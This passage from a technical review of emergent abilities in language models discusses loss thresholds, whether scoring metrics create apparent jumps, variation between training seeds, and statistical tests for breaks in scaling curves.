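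To separate the two, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, up to 2.5 or 3 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 to 70 points per model. On each of 12 tests, the three sizes fell on nearly the same curve. Another 28 models with 300M to 6B parameters, trained in separate runs of different lengths, followed the same curves.

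On eight tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, accuracy improved from the beginning. On MMLU, the school maths problems of GSM8K and the Chinese counterparts of both, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 11%. The four tests differ in language and format, so a shared threshold is surprising.

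Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct option and then with the Brier score, and the turning point remained under both. The Brier score also improved before the threshold, but it was no better than the 0.75 of a uniform guess until the loss fell to 2.2. The answer format probably isn't the cause, since the reading test RACE also has multiple-choice questions with worked examples and shows no plateau.

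This is the best evidence against a purely metric-based explanation, because the checkpoints are closely spaced and the continuous metrics have a proper baseline. However, it covers only two of the four tests. GSM8K was still scored by exact match on the final answer after several written steps, so p^L could produce a plateau there by itself. The experiment also shows where improvement starts, which is different from showing a jump. In the hinge model, 2.2 is a breakpoint, and the slope beyond it may be quite ordinary.

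A threshold in loss can be converted into a parameter count if all the models train on the same number of tokens. Suppose the loss is

L∞ + (N0/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling would remove. Accuracy leaves chance when the loss reaches a threshold η, at a model size of

N = N0 · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

With invented values of L∞ = 1.7, N0 = 1B, α = 0.3 and a loss threshold of η = 2.2, the floor is 10B parameters. Underestimating η by 0.1 would roughly double the floor, to 21B.

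A loss of 2.2 also has no fixed meaning outside this experiment. Pre-training loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer splits it, so Du and colleagues warn against comparing values between model families. They suggest testing all models on a shared public text and correcting for vocabulary size.

Later work supports the loss axis under similar conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that loss corresponds to capability across sizes, architectures and tokenizers, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tested the idea on small models that had to recall and continue sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models learned to do this from fewer training examples, but most abilities appeared at nearly the same loss in every size. On one measure, the smallest model transitioned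 at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others, a noticeable gap given that other transitions came at losses of about 0.065 and 0.1.

### Why a smooth measure may not predict accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that converting the log-probability of the correct answer into accuracy loses information a forecaster needs, so a smooth trend in log-probability is not enough to predict accuracy. They tested five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and followed the score on each question through every stage of the calculation.

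A model gives the correct option a probability among all the tokens in its vocabulary. Dividing this by the total probability of the available options gives the correct option's share, and the model gets the question right if that share is the largest. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute on about 90% of the questions. After the division, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and converting the shares to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

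Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose the correct option out of four has a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, and incorrectly if one of them has 0.6. A larger model can also give the correct option a higher probability and still get the question wrong if a wrong option remains more probable.

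| Option | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 6% |
| Wrong, strongest | 1% | 9% |
| Wrong, other two together | 1% | 1% |
| Correct option's share | 50% | 37.5% |
| Marked right? | yes | no |

The probability of the correct option has tripled because the larger model has learned that answers of this kind are likely here, but the probability of a wrong option has risen even more. In the real data, the probabilities of wrong options also tended to rise with compute, and they varied by several orders of magnitude for any given probability of the correct option.

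Such changes don't cancel out over many questions, because a model gets a question wrong whenever any single wrong option overtakes the correct one. The Brier score doesn't solve the problem, because it is calculated after the division. This qualifies the 2023 argument, in which switching to the Brier score made LaMDA's improvement look predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but they leave open whether such forecasts would be accurate enough.

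Recent attempts to predict accuracy from loss have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-analysed existing data and found a close linear fit, after suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the trend. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) compares models' answers with those of people in surveys and psychology experiments. The tasks and prompts had been adjusted so that loss would predict accuracy, but an S-curve explained more than 40% of the variation in only 15 of 24 psychology experiments, compared with 16 of 17 regions on the survey questions.

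Averaging may be part of the difficulty. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that an average loss hides changes on individual tokens, and that no single type of curve fits every task. It proposes a neural network that predicts accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the accuracies observed so far. Over 66 tasks, the network's predictions were 44% better on average than those of logistic curves. But such forecasts give little insight into why accuracy rises.

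### Which metric is the right one

The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in use. A program with one wrong character, for example, may be useless. Wei and colleagues consider exact match the only sensible metric for two of their tasks, unscrambling words and copying text according to a rule. When the all-or-nothing score is the useful one, a jump in it is a real change for users, even if it comes from gradual improvement per token.

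Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny this. They write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no study of whether people's judgements have thresholds. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* reads their argument as a claim about predictability, which leaves researchers free to use discontinuous metrics. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and that models may still have emergent ones.

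The choice of score depends on the purpose. A developer deciding whether a model can do a job should use the score that defines success in that job, and use it to find the floor. Someone watching for a dangerous ability also needs a measure that rises earlier, because most of the progress may happen before exact match rises above zero. For multiple-choice tests, the correct option's lead is a better early measure than its log-probability, because the lead takes the wrong options into account.

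### What a change of metric can settle

Because p^L rises whenever p does, exact-match scoring can make a gain too small to measure but can't remove it. If the p^L explanation is right and token-level accuracy improves steadily, small models should get some whole answers right on a large enough test, at roughly the rate p^L implies or somewhat above it. GPT-3's arithmetic results roughly matched this prediction. If accuracy still plateaus on a long multiple-choice test, and the correct option's lead over the others is also flat, the scoring rule is not the cause.

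Models may have changed abruptly even if a continuous metric gives a smooth curve. The curve may average over many questions that each switched suddenly, or the tested sizes may be too far apart to reveal a break. If the curve is still sharp under a continuous metric, the scoring threshold didn't cause the jump, but part of the curve's shape may still come from the logarithmic axis. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends checking whether a jump survives changes of metric, prompt and difficulty, and looking for measurements inside the model that change before accuracy does.

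By 2026, reviewers mostly agreed that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches this conclusion because researchers also see sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. Much of this evidence comes from tracking one model during training. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in continuous measures as small models train. A sudden change during training need not produce a sudden change across sizes, because a comparison across sizes uses only each model's final state. That final state can depend on the seed, and Berti and colleagues note that repeated runs can fall into two separate clusters even under continuous metrics.

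## What repeated training runs show

Most emergence curves use one training run per model size, because training large models is expensive. The outcome of a run depends partly on its seed, which sets the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data. The error bars in earlier sections don't include this variation.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured this by training small transformers with 200 seeds at each size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They wrote each answer backwards, so that the digits came in the order that carries arise, and had hints marking which digits belonged together. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60. Zhao and colleagues varied model size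 by changing either the depth (number of layers) or the width (number of attention heads in each layer).

Each addition model answered 64,000 test questions, so the standard error from the choice of questions was at most 0.2 percentage points. Yet at many sizes, the models split into two clusters, those with accuracy near zero and those that often added the longer numbers correctly.

As model size increased, the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the mode (the most common result) stayed near zero while most runs failed, then jumped to a high accuracy once successes became more common. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually get a result near the mode, so the curve is likely to jump even if the chance of success changes gradually.

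Zhao and colleagues also drew a separate curve for each seed. On the counting task, one seed produced a sudden jump and another an almost straight line, with the same data and training settings. They picked these two curves as the extremes of 250, so the curves show the range of results, not typical ones. As they point out, using the same seed number at two model sizes doesn't give the models related starting points, so each curve is in effect a series of independent draws.

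### Eight possible curves for one task

In another invented task, each training run of the 8B, 16B or 32B model either fails and scores 25% or succeeds and scores 85%. The chance of success is 20% at 8B, 50% at 16B and 80% at 32B. With one independent run per size, eight curves are possible.

| 8B | 16B | 32B | Probability | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 8% | The ability never appears |
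| 25% | 25% | 85% | 32% | A jump at 32B |
| 25% | 85% | 25% | 8% | A jump at 16B, then a collapse |
| 25% | 85% | 85% | 32% | A jump at 16B |
| 85% | 25% | 25% | 2% | Only the smallest model succeeds |
| 85% | 25% | 85% | 8% | A dip at 16B |
| 85% | 85% | 25% | 2% | A collapse at 32B |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 8% | All three models succeed |

There is a 64% chance of a single clean jump, and a 20% chance that a larger model does worse than a smaller one. Average accuracy over many runs would be 37%, 55% and 73%, which fall on a straight line when plotted against log parameter count.

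If the floor is the first model above 50% accuracy, it has a 20% chance of falling at 8B, a 40% chance at 16B and a 32% chance at 32B. There is an 8% chance that no model in the ladder passes 50%. Two laboratories that followed the same recipe with different seeds would reach the same conclusion only 31% of the time.

Only more training runs can reduce the uncertainty about a run's chance of success. A larger test wouldn't help, because at 16B the standard deviation between runs is 30 percentage points, about ten times the standard error from using 200 questions. The uncertainty shrinks slowly as runs are added. Five successes in ten runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 24 to 76%, while 100 successes in 200 runs give 43 to 57%.

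### The minimum capacity

None of the smallest addition models could handle the longer numbers. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the width was fixed at eight heads, and at two heads when the depth was fixed at six layers. Zhao and colleagues call the smallest size with successful runs the minimum capacity for the task. The successful runs formed a cluster far from the failing ones as soon as they appeared, so the two groups did not drift apart gradually. The mode across runs jumped only at a larger size, so a curve with one run per size would probably put the floor too high.

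To follow this change, they measured how far the scores at each model size would have to move to match those of the largest models. This distance dropped sharply at the minimum capacity, then shrank slowly, even at the size where the mode of the scores jumped.

The counting task shows most clearly that some models are too small. Models with a single layer counted almost perfectly at the trained lengths, but none, at any width, could count sequences of length 60.

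A minimum estimated this way depends on the number of runs. If all 200 runs fail, the Wilson interval for the chance of success still extends to 1.9%, and if there are only ten runs and all fail, it extends to 28%. The minimum of three layers for addition is also less certain than it seems, because an appendix to the study lists two-layer models among those with the clearest split into two clusters.

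A larger model can also be less likely to learn a task. When Zhao and colleagues widened the four-layer counting models, average accuracy fell before it rose. The average among successful runs, defined here as those above 50% accuracy, kept rising with width, so the dip came entirely from a temporary fall in the share of runs that succeeded. With only one run per size, the dip would look as if larger models had lost the ability.

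### Whether exact match creates the clusters

Exact-match scoring could create two clusters out of a continuous range of models. Suppose four seeds produce models with losses of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per token. If an answer has 40 tokens and each token has the same loss, the models' chances of getting the whole answer right are about 96%, 67%, 2% and 0%. The losses are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but three of the four scores are close to 0% or 100%.

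Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the addition models with a continuous metric. They took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over all the answers. The models still formed two clusters. The split was less distinct for counting, where the failing runs were more spread out.

The metric scores each answer by its worst token because errors were rare and an average over all tokens would have hidden them. It has no cut-off, but one bad digit can still determine the score for a whole answer. The clusters are therefore not just an effect of exact-match scoring, though they might not appear under every continuous metric.

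### Clusters in grammar and multiple-choice questions

Zhao and colleagues next trained small language models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead would write "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data was consistent with both rules, but the models also practised copying statements, and some of those statements favoured the correct rule.

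When 90% of the copied statements were of that kind, the three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Each six-layer model applied one rule consistently, but for some it was the wrong rule. With a 50% cut-off, a typical three-layer model would count as having the ability, while some six-layer models would not.

For a test closer to ordinary practice, they used two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters. Training such models from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute, so they replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained the whole model further on news articles mixed with practice questions for MMLU. The table gives the results for the 0.5B model, with 80 different reinitialisations per mixture.

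| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All at about 25% or above |

Guessing gives 25%, so the runs near 0% were not producing valid answers, because they had failed to relearn the multiple-choice format. Runs in the upper cluster had learned the format, but one that scored only 25% showed no knowledge of the subjects. The split is therefore mostly between models that can answer in the required form and models that can't, which is the problem Merrill and colleagues encountered with forecasts.

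The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the MMLU answers. They rejected a single peak for the 10% mixture (p < 0.001) using Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest single-peaked distribution. This loss also revealed clusters among the 5% runs, almost all of which had the same near-zero accuracy. The overall training loss of the 80 models, however, formed one smooth peak, so a developer who watched only training loss would not have seen the runs splitting.

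With the 10% mixture, the 1.5B models all scored about 25% or more, while the 0.5B models split. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to size, but the 1.5B models went through the training data five times and the 0.5B models only twice, so longer training may explain part of the difference. An appendix gives 20 seeds per mixture for the 1.5B model, while the main text gives 80.

It is hard to know how much seeds would matter in full-scale training. Reinitialised models share almost all their starting parameters, which could make them more alike than models trained from scratch. But damaging a trained model and giving it little time to recover could make failure more common than usual. The addition, counting and grammar tests all use examples unlike those in training, and differences between seeds tend to be largest on such examples.

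Scores on broad tests probably vary less between runs. If a test covers 100 equally weighted abilities and each run independently has an even chance of learning each one, the standard deviation between runs falls from the 30 points in the invented example to 3. The models that Du and colleagues trained separately also followed nearly the same curves on 12 tests. A floor for one narrow ability is therefore much more likely to depend on luck than a floor for a broad exam.

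### Ten seeds per size in Pythia

Pythia is a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training and repeated runs at the smaller sizes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* uses ten Pythia seeds at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. These models were trained from scratch on ordinary text, so the doubts about reinitialisation don't apply to them.

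On the task of completing a repeated list of numbers, all ten seeds succeeded at 160M and 410M, but only some did at smaller sizes. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and the result comes from a single prompt. A further analysis used several prompts, but it covers only the seven 410M seeds that copied correctly on all of them. Another of the study's tasks is working out which of two people in a sentence received something, an ability that most seeds of about 124M parameters often lack.

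The checkpoints also show when each model acquired the ability. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied from seed to seed, but it came earlier on average in larger models.

Some runs may therefore have failed because they stopped too soon. Suppose a model has a constant chance of acquiring an ability at each training step, and half of the runs acquire it by the end. A model that learns twice as fast would then succeed in 75% of runs, and so would the original model if it trained for twice as long. Stopping too soon is less likely to explain the failures in addition and counting, because Zhao and colleagues trained those models until they stopped improving on the training data.

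The jumps coincided with changes in the models' attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. To continue a repeated list, some heads have to attend to the previous token while others attend to the earlier copy. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved a task and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint already had most of what the task required apart from those patterns.

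In separate experiments on artificial data, models with more heads reached a lower loss. The researchers suggest that each head has its own chance of finding the right pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to find it. If each head independently had a 5% chance, a model would succeed 34% of the time with 8 heads, 56% with 16 and 81% with 32. Each run would still either find the pattern or miss it, but the chance of success would rise smoothly with size. This explanation for the gradual rise is plausible, but the evidence comes from simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters.

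### Interference from frequent tasks

Some small models never learn a task they could represent, and chance doesn't explain why. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to competition from more frequent tasks. They trained five OLMo models, labelled 4M to 4B, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and added examples of two artificial tasks.

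Both tasks used 100 random tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two tokens and had to predict whether the first had the smaller value. In modular addition, it had to predict the token whose value was their sum modulo 100. The model never saw the values and had to infer them from the examples. Huang and colleagues held out half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so they could tell whether the model had learned the rule or memorised the answers.

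The frequency of the examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a full run of about 50,000 batches contained only 5,000 examples. Larger models learned rarer tasks and could apply the rules to new pairs. The floor for a task therefore depends on how often the task appears in the training data, and a developer may be able to lower it by adding examples.

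In the proposed mechanism, a small model never finishes learning the frequent tasks, so every batch of ordinary text keeps changing its parameters substantially. These changes overwrite most of what the model learned from the last example of a rare task, and it has to start again with the next one. A larger model has enough capacity to learn the frequent tasks well. Ordinary text then changes its parameters less, so the model retains enough from each rare example for the next one to build on.

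To test this, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of rare examples constant but changed their spacing. A run with 100 examples every 100 batches ended with a higher loss on the task than a run with one example in every batch. Since the total was the same, the difference supports the idea that models forget between examples. In a simplified network, narrow versions lost almost everything they had learned from one example before the next, while wide versions kept enough to make progress.

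They also measured the cosine similarity between the parameter changes caused by ordinary text and the direction that would most improve the comparison task. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Among selected neurons in the first layer, it was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and about 0.00 ± 0.02 in the 1B model. A positive average would help the task, so the evidence for interference is the large fluctuation in the small model. This fits the proposed mechanism but is weaker evidence than the spacing experiment, which changed the suspected cause directly.

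The simplified theory also gives a formula for the minimum width. A feature is a piece of information that the model can store, and its utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by its importance for that task. A model of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. A rare feature with frequency π and importance λ can therefore be learned once

μ_N ≤ π·λ,

where μ_N is the utility of the Nth most useful feature of the frequent tasks. Suppose that μ_N = 1/N², and that a rare task makes up 0.25% of the data and has one feature of importance 1. The condition is 1/N² ≤ 0.0025, so the minimum width is 20. If the task were four times as common, the minimum would be 10.

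Every model in this simplified setting could have learned each task in isolation, so the minimum depends on the data mixture as well as the model. The minimum capacity found in other experiments may also depend on both. Huang and colleagues don't present their account as a complete explanation of scaling, and they didn't test models larger than 4B. They varied size and frequency but not the seed, so their results don't show how the chance of success changes near the minimum.

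### Sharp curves for skills and a smooth total

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea that a gradual average can be made up of sudden steps to an artificial problem with several skills. Each question names a skill and gives a string of 32 ones and zeros. For each skill, the answer depends on whether three particular positions contain an odd or even number of ones. The frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to k^(−(α + 1)), where α is positive.

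The network has one layer of hidden units. Nam and colleagues first trained it on a single skill and found that it needed about four units. They then assumed that a network with N units learns the most common skill first, then the next, using four units for each. The kth most common skill is therefore absent up to 4(k − 1) units and fully learned at 4k. The total loss is proportional to the share of questions that involve skills not yet learned, and this share falls roughly as N^(−α).

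The next table works this out for α = 1 and an unlimited number of skills.

| Hidden units | Skills learned | Questions from unlearned skills |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 39% |
| 8 | 2 | 24% |
| 16 | 4 | 13% |
| 32 | 8 | 7% |
| 64 | 16 | 4% |

The last column falls steadily, and once the network has a few skills, each doubling of its size cuts the value by nearly half. Yet the eighth skill goes from absent to complete between 28 and 32 units, only a 14% increase in size. Rarer skills have even steeper curves on a logarithmic axis because they appear in larger networks, where four extra units are a smaller fraction of the total.

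The prediction agreed well with the average results of networks trained on five skills, but individual runs varied a lot when network size was the limiting factor. Nam and colleagues found that a network occasionally used its units for a rare skill instead of a more common one. Skill frequency sets the usual order in which skills appear, but the random seed can change which skills a small network learns, even in this simple problem.

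### Reporting a minimum and a probability

These results support defining two floors for a narrow ability. One is the minimum capacity, estimated by the smallest size at which any run succeeds. The other is the size at which the chance of success reaches a chosen level, such as 50% or 90%. On the invented task with success rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, the minimum capacity is 8B or less, the 50% floor is 16B, and the 90% floor is above 32B. With only one run per size, the smallest successful model could be larger than the minimum capacity, or it could be a lucky run far below the size at which success is likely.

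The minimum matters more for a dangerous ability, while someone planning an expensive training run needs the probability. In both cases, the report should include the number of runs per size and the cut-off for success. It should also describe the training data and training length, because either can move both floors.

Repeated runs take the least compute at small sizes, where they are also most useful for finding the smallest size at which an ability can appear. In a hypothetical example, training one 64B model takes as much compute as training eight 8B models on the same number of tokens each. If each 8B run has a 20% chance of showing the ability, eight runs have an 83% chance of showing it at least once.

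## Testing for a break in the curve

The claim that an ability appears suddenly is about the shape of the curve, so a tester can check it against other shapes. In the table, N is model size, g is chance level and c is the ceiling.

| Shape | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b · log N |
| S-curve | g + (c − g)/(1 + e^(−(log N − m)/w)) |
| Hinge | g + s · max(0, log N − log N0) |
| Step | g below N0, h from N0 upwards |

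The S-curve and the hinge are the same as in earlier sections. Only the step has a jump, but the S-curve approaches a step as its width w shrinks.

### Why a difference across a cut proves little

Pooling the models on either side of a chosen size and showing that the larger ones do significantly better establishes only that accuracy rises with size, which nobody disputes. It doesn't show that the curve has a break. Suppose eight models rise steadily by exactly 5 points per doubling, from 30% to 65%, with no break, and each answers 200 questions. Wherever the tester puts the cut, the larger models average exactly 20 points more than the smaller ones, and that gap is more than five standard errors at all seven possible cuts.

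Evidence for a break has to show that curves without one fit worse.

### Fitting the shapes to the invented ladder

The next table shows each shape fitted to the invented ladder by maximum likelihood, with chance fixed at 25% for every shape except the straight line. It also includes a hinge with an upper limit on accuracy. Deviance measures misfit and is zero when a curve passes through every result. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of 2 for each fitted constant, and lower values are better. The last column comes from refitting each shape without the 64B model, which scored 86%.

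| Shape | Constants | Deviance | AIC | Forecast for 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 57 | 61 | 80% |
| Step | 2 | 58 | 62 | 74% |
| Hinge | 2 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 100% |
| Hinge with upper limit | 3 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 82–100% |
| S-curve | 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 88% |

The S-curve, which has no break, fits better than both the hinge and the straight line. The hinge fits far better than the straight line, but that shows only that the curve bends. A tester who compared only the hinge and the line would mistake this for overwhelming evidence of a break at 2.9B.

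The hinge with an upper limit, which has two sharp corners, fits almost as well as the S-curve. Their AICs differ by 1.6, and analysts usually treat a difference below 2 as too small to favor either curve. Eight models are enough to reject a straight line and a single step, but not to tell whether the rise has sharp corners or is smooth.

Forecasting left-out models is a useful second check, because a flexible curve can't do well just by closely fitting the models it was given. A single forecast is weak evidence, though, since the straight line comes second in the last column despite fitting the other models badly.

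*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with the Pythia models. It fits curves to the five sizes from 70M to 1.4B, then predicts results at 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a simple power law's predictions were off by 22% on average. Adding one constant, for the loss that no amount of scaling removes, reduced the error to 5.9%. For models trained on data without duplicates, the same change reduced the error from 22% to 10.2%. Someone who tried only the simple power law would have seen the large models deviate from the trend, and could have mistaken a poor choice of curve for a break.

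### The p-value when nobody knows where the break is

A step or hinge has a breakpoint N0, which has no meaning if the curve has no break. The tester also picks the N0 that gives the strongest evidence for a break. Standard chi-squared tables assume N0 was fixed in advance, so they give p-values that are too small.

Robert Davies analysed this problem in 1977 and 1987. In 1993 Donald Andrews published corrected thresholds for long series. If the search for a break in one coefficient covers the middle 70% of the series, the 5% threshold is just under 9 instead of the usual 3.84. Bruce Hansen later developed a way to simulate p-values for threshold regression, in which a relationship changes once some variable passes an unknown value.

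Searching for the break raises the chance of a false positive even when there are only a few models. Suppose eight models are all guessing, and a tester compares the models above and below each of the seven possible cuts at the 5% level. At least one cut will look significant roughly a fifth of the time.

Andrews's thresholds assume far more than eight observations, so simulation is safer for an emergence curve:

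1. Fit the S-curve and record its deviance.
2. Add a jump to the S-curve in each gap between neighbouring sizes, refit, and record the largest improvement in deviance.
3. Use the accuracies from the plain S-curve to draw a new number of right answers for every model.
4. Repeat the first two steps on the simulated results, including the search over gaps.
5. After several thousand simulations, take the share in which the improvement was at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

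The invented ladder doesn't need the simulation, because the S-curve's deviance is about 0.46 and no added jump can reduce it by more than that. Chance alone would produce an improvement of at least 0.46 about half the time in a single gap chosen beforehand, and more often in a search over seven gaps, so the p-value is above 0.5. Real results would rarely lie this close to a smooth curve.

### How large a jump eight models could reveal

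A high p-value is weak evidence against a jump if the test had little chance of detecting one. Suppose the invented curve jumps between 8B and 16B. A large-sample calculation gives the estimated jump a standard error of about 14 points. The error is this large because steepening the S-curve changes the eight accuracies in nearly the same way as adding a jump.

The jump would have to be about 39 points for a test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even if the tester knew which gap to examine. Accuracy rises by only 23 points across that gap. With 2,000 questions per model, the detectable jump falls to about 12 points, though searching all the gaps would raise it.

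As with the earlier three-model ladder, more questions wouldn't show how accuracy changes between neighboring model sizes. Between 8B and 16B, for example, accuracy could jump at 11B or climb evenly. Each intermediate model narrows the gap without closing it, so a ladder can at most show that a rise happens within a certain ratio of sizes.

Testing only a few model sizes can leave simpler questions just as unresolved. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) used a decision rule fixed in advance to test whether the onset of certain changes inside models shifts with model size. Across six sizes from 160M to 12B parameters, the estimated slope was +0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to +0.87. The data were compatible with a clear trend in either direction, and the study recorded the result as indeterminate.

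### Which noise to count

The calculations so far include only the error from the choice of questions. A fuller variance for one point on the curve is

p(1 − p)/n + σ_run² + σ_model²,

where σ_run is the standard deviation between training runs of the same recipe and σ_model is the standard deviation between different recipes of the same size. The terms to include depend on the claim. For a statement about eight particular trained models, the first term is enough. A statement about the recipe needs the second, and one about models of a given size in general needs all three.

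The extra terms can change the test's result. If the invented models' accuracies varied by 5 points between runs, the test would still reject a straight line at about the 1% level. If they varied by 10 points, a straight line would fit acceptably (p ≈ 0.5), and the ladder would no longer show even that the curve bends.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) shows how much can depend on which models are tested. In its game, two agents each have a case with a hidden unsafe option. An agent can give up a reward to learn its partner's unsafe option and post a warning, and the team succeeds if both agents choose the best safe option. Malenfant tested 14 open models with 0.6B to 55B active parameters. Before any extra training, the models with 4B, 32B and 55B succeeded in 20 to 27% of games, while the other 11, including one with 27B, succeeded in at most 1.2%.

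The floor is 4B with a cut-off of 15%, which is a little above the 11.7% average for random play. To bootstrap the models, an analyst draws 14 from the list with replacement and finds the floor in the new list. The probabilities can be calculated exactly for these data.

| Floor in the resampled list | Probability |
|---|---|
| 4B | 65% |
| 32B | 24% |
| 55B | 8% |
| No model passes | 3% |

The 4B floor depends on one model, and when a bootstrap resample omits that model, the floor rises at least eightfold. Testing the same 14 models on more games would not reveal this dependence. The bootstrap probably also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the models as independent when four of them are from the Qwen series.

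A simpler check is to delete one model at a time and repeat the analysis. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) did this when reanalysing published results on the order in which models acquire tasks. One comparison stayed positive whichever model was removed. Results based on the steepest part of each curve changed with the deletions, and the study calls them exploratory. Most claims of a break also depend on the steepest part of the curve.

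### Breakthroughness and linearity

The emergence score of 13.8 calculated earlier for the invented ladder is one of two measures from the developers of BIG-Bench, who call it breakthroughness. The other is linearity. As Zhao and colleagues restate them, both divide I, the signed difference between the best and worst accuracies, by a typical step from one model to the next:

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

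breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps).

The invented steps are 2.5, −1, 4.5, 12, 23, 17 and 4 points, and I is 62. The root mean square of the steps is 12.0, so linearity is 5.2. Breakthroughness is higher because it uses the median, which doesn't depend on the size of the few large steps. The highest possible linearity for eight models is 7, which requires evenly spaced accuracies. A single jump between two flat stretches has a linearity of 2.6 and infinite breakthroughness.

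A smooth curve can have high breakthroughness. The S-curve fitted to the invented ladder scores 12.5. Adding a model midway between each neighbouring pair on the logarithmic axis, with accuracies on the same curve, raises the score to about 21. Scores from ladders with different numbers of models are therefore not comparable.

Neither formula uses the models' sizes, so a given change in accuracy counts the same whether the next model is twice as large or forty times as large. The formulas also ignore the number of questions, and eight models that are all guessing typically get a breakthroughness of about 3 or −3. The scores also depend on the seed, since Zhao and colleagues used these two measures to choose their sudden and nearly straight counting curves. The measures are useful for screening hundreds of tasks, but a high score is only a reason to examine a task more closely.

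### Broken neural scaling laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a family of smooth curves that can bend several times:

y = a + b · x^(−c0) · Π (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i · f_i)

Here y is a measure such as the error rate, x is the quantity being scaled, and the product has one factor for each of n breaks. As x grows, y approaches the limit a. On a log-log plot, b sets the starting height and c0 sets the initial slope. Break i occurs at x = d_i and changes the slope by c_i. A smaller f_i makes the bend sharper.

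"Break" has a weaker meaning here than usual, because even an ordinary S-curve counts as having one. For a task that starts at chance, c0 is zero and b is the chance error rate minus a. With one break and c1 = 1/f1, the formula then becomes an S-curve in log x. The S-curve from the first section has this form, with a = 12%, d1 = 12.6B and f1 = 0.46, so its midpoint, 12.6B, counts as a break.

Caballero and colleagues define "emergent" behaviour as any curve with at least one such break, and accept that this covers nearly every plot in their paper. A good fit with one break is therefore not evidence that the change is sudden. The sharpness f1 is more informative, and a claim of a sudden change should report an interval for f1 that includes only small values.

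With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so the fair test is how well it predicts results it wasn't fitted to. Caballero and colleagues fitted it to results from smaller training sets and used it to predict results from larger ones. It gave the best forecast on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the best of four simpler formulas did so on 14% and 10%. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points to a likely reason: many real curves start flat and then begin to fall, a shape that the simplest formulas can't produce.

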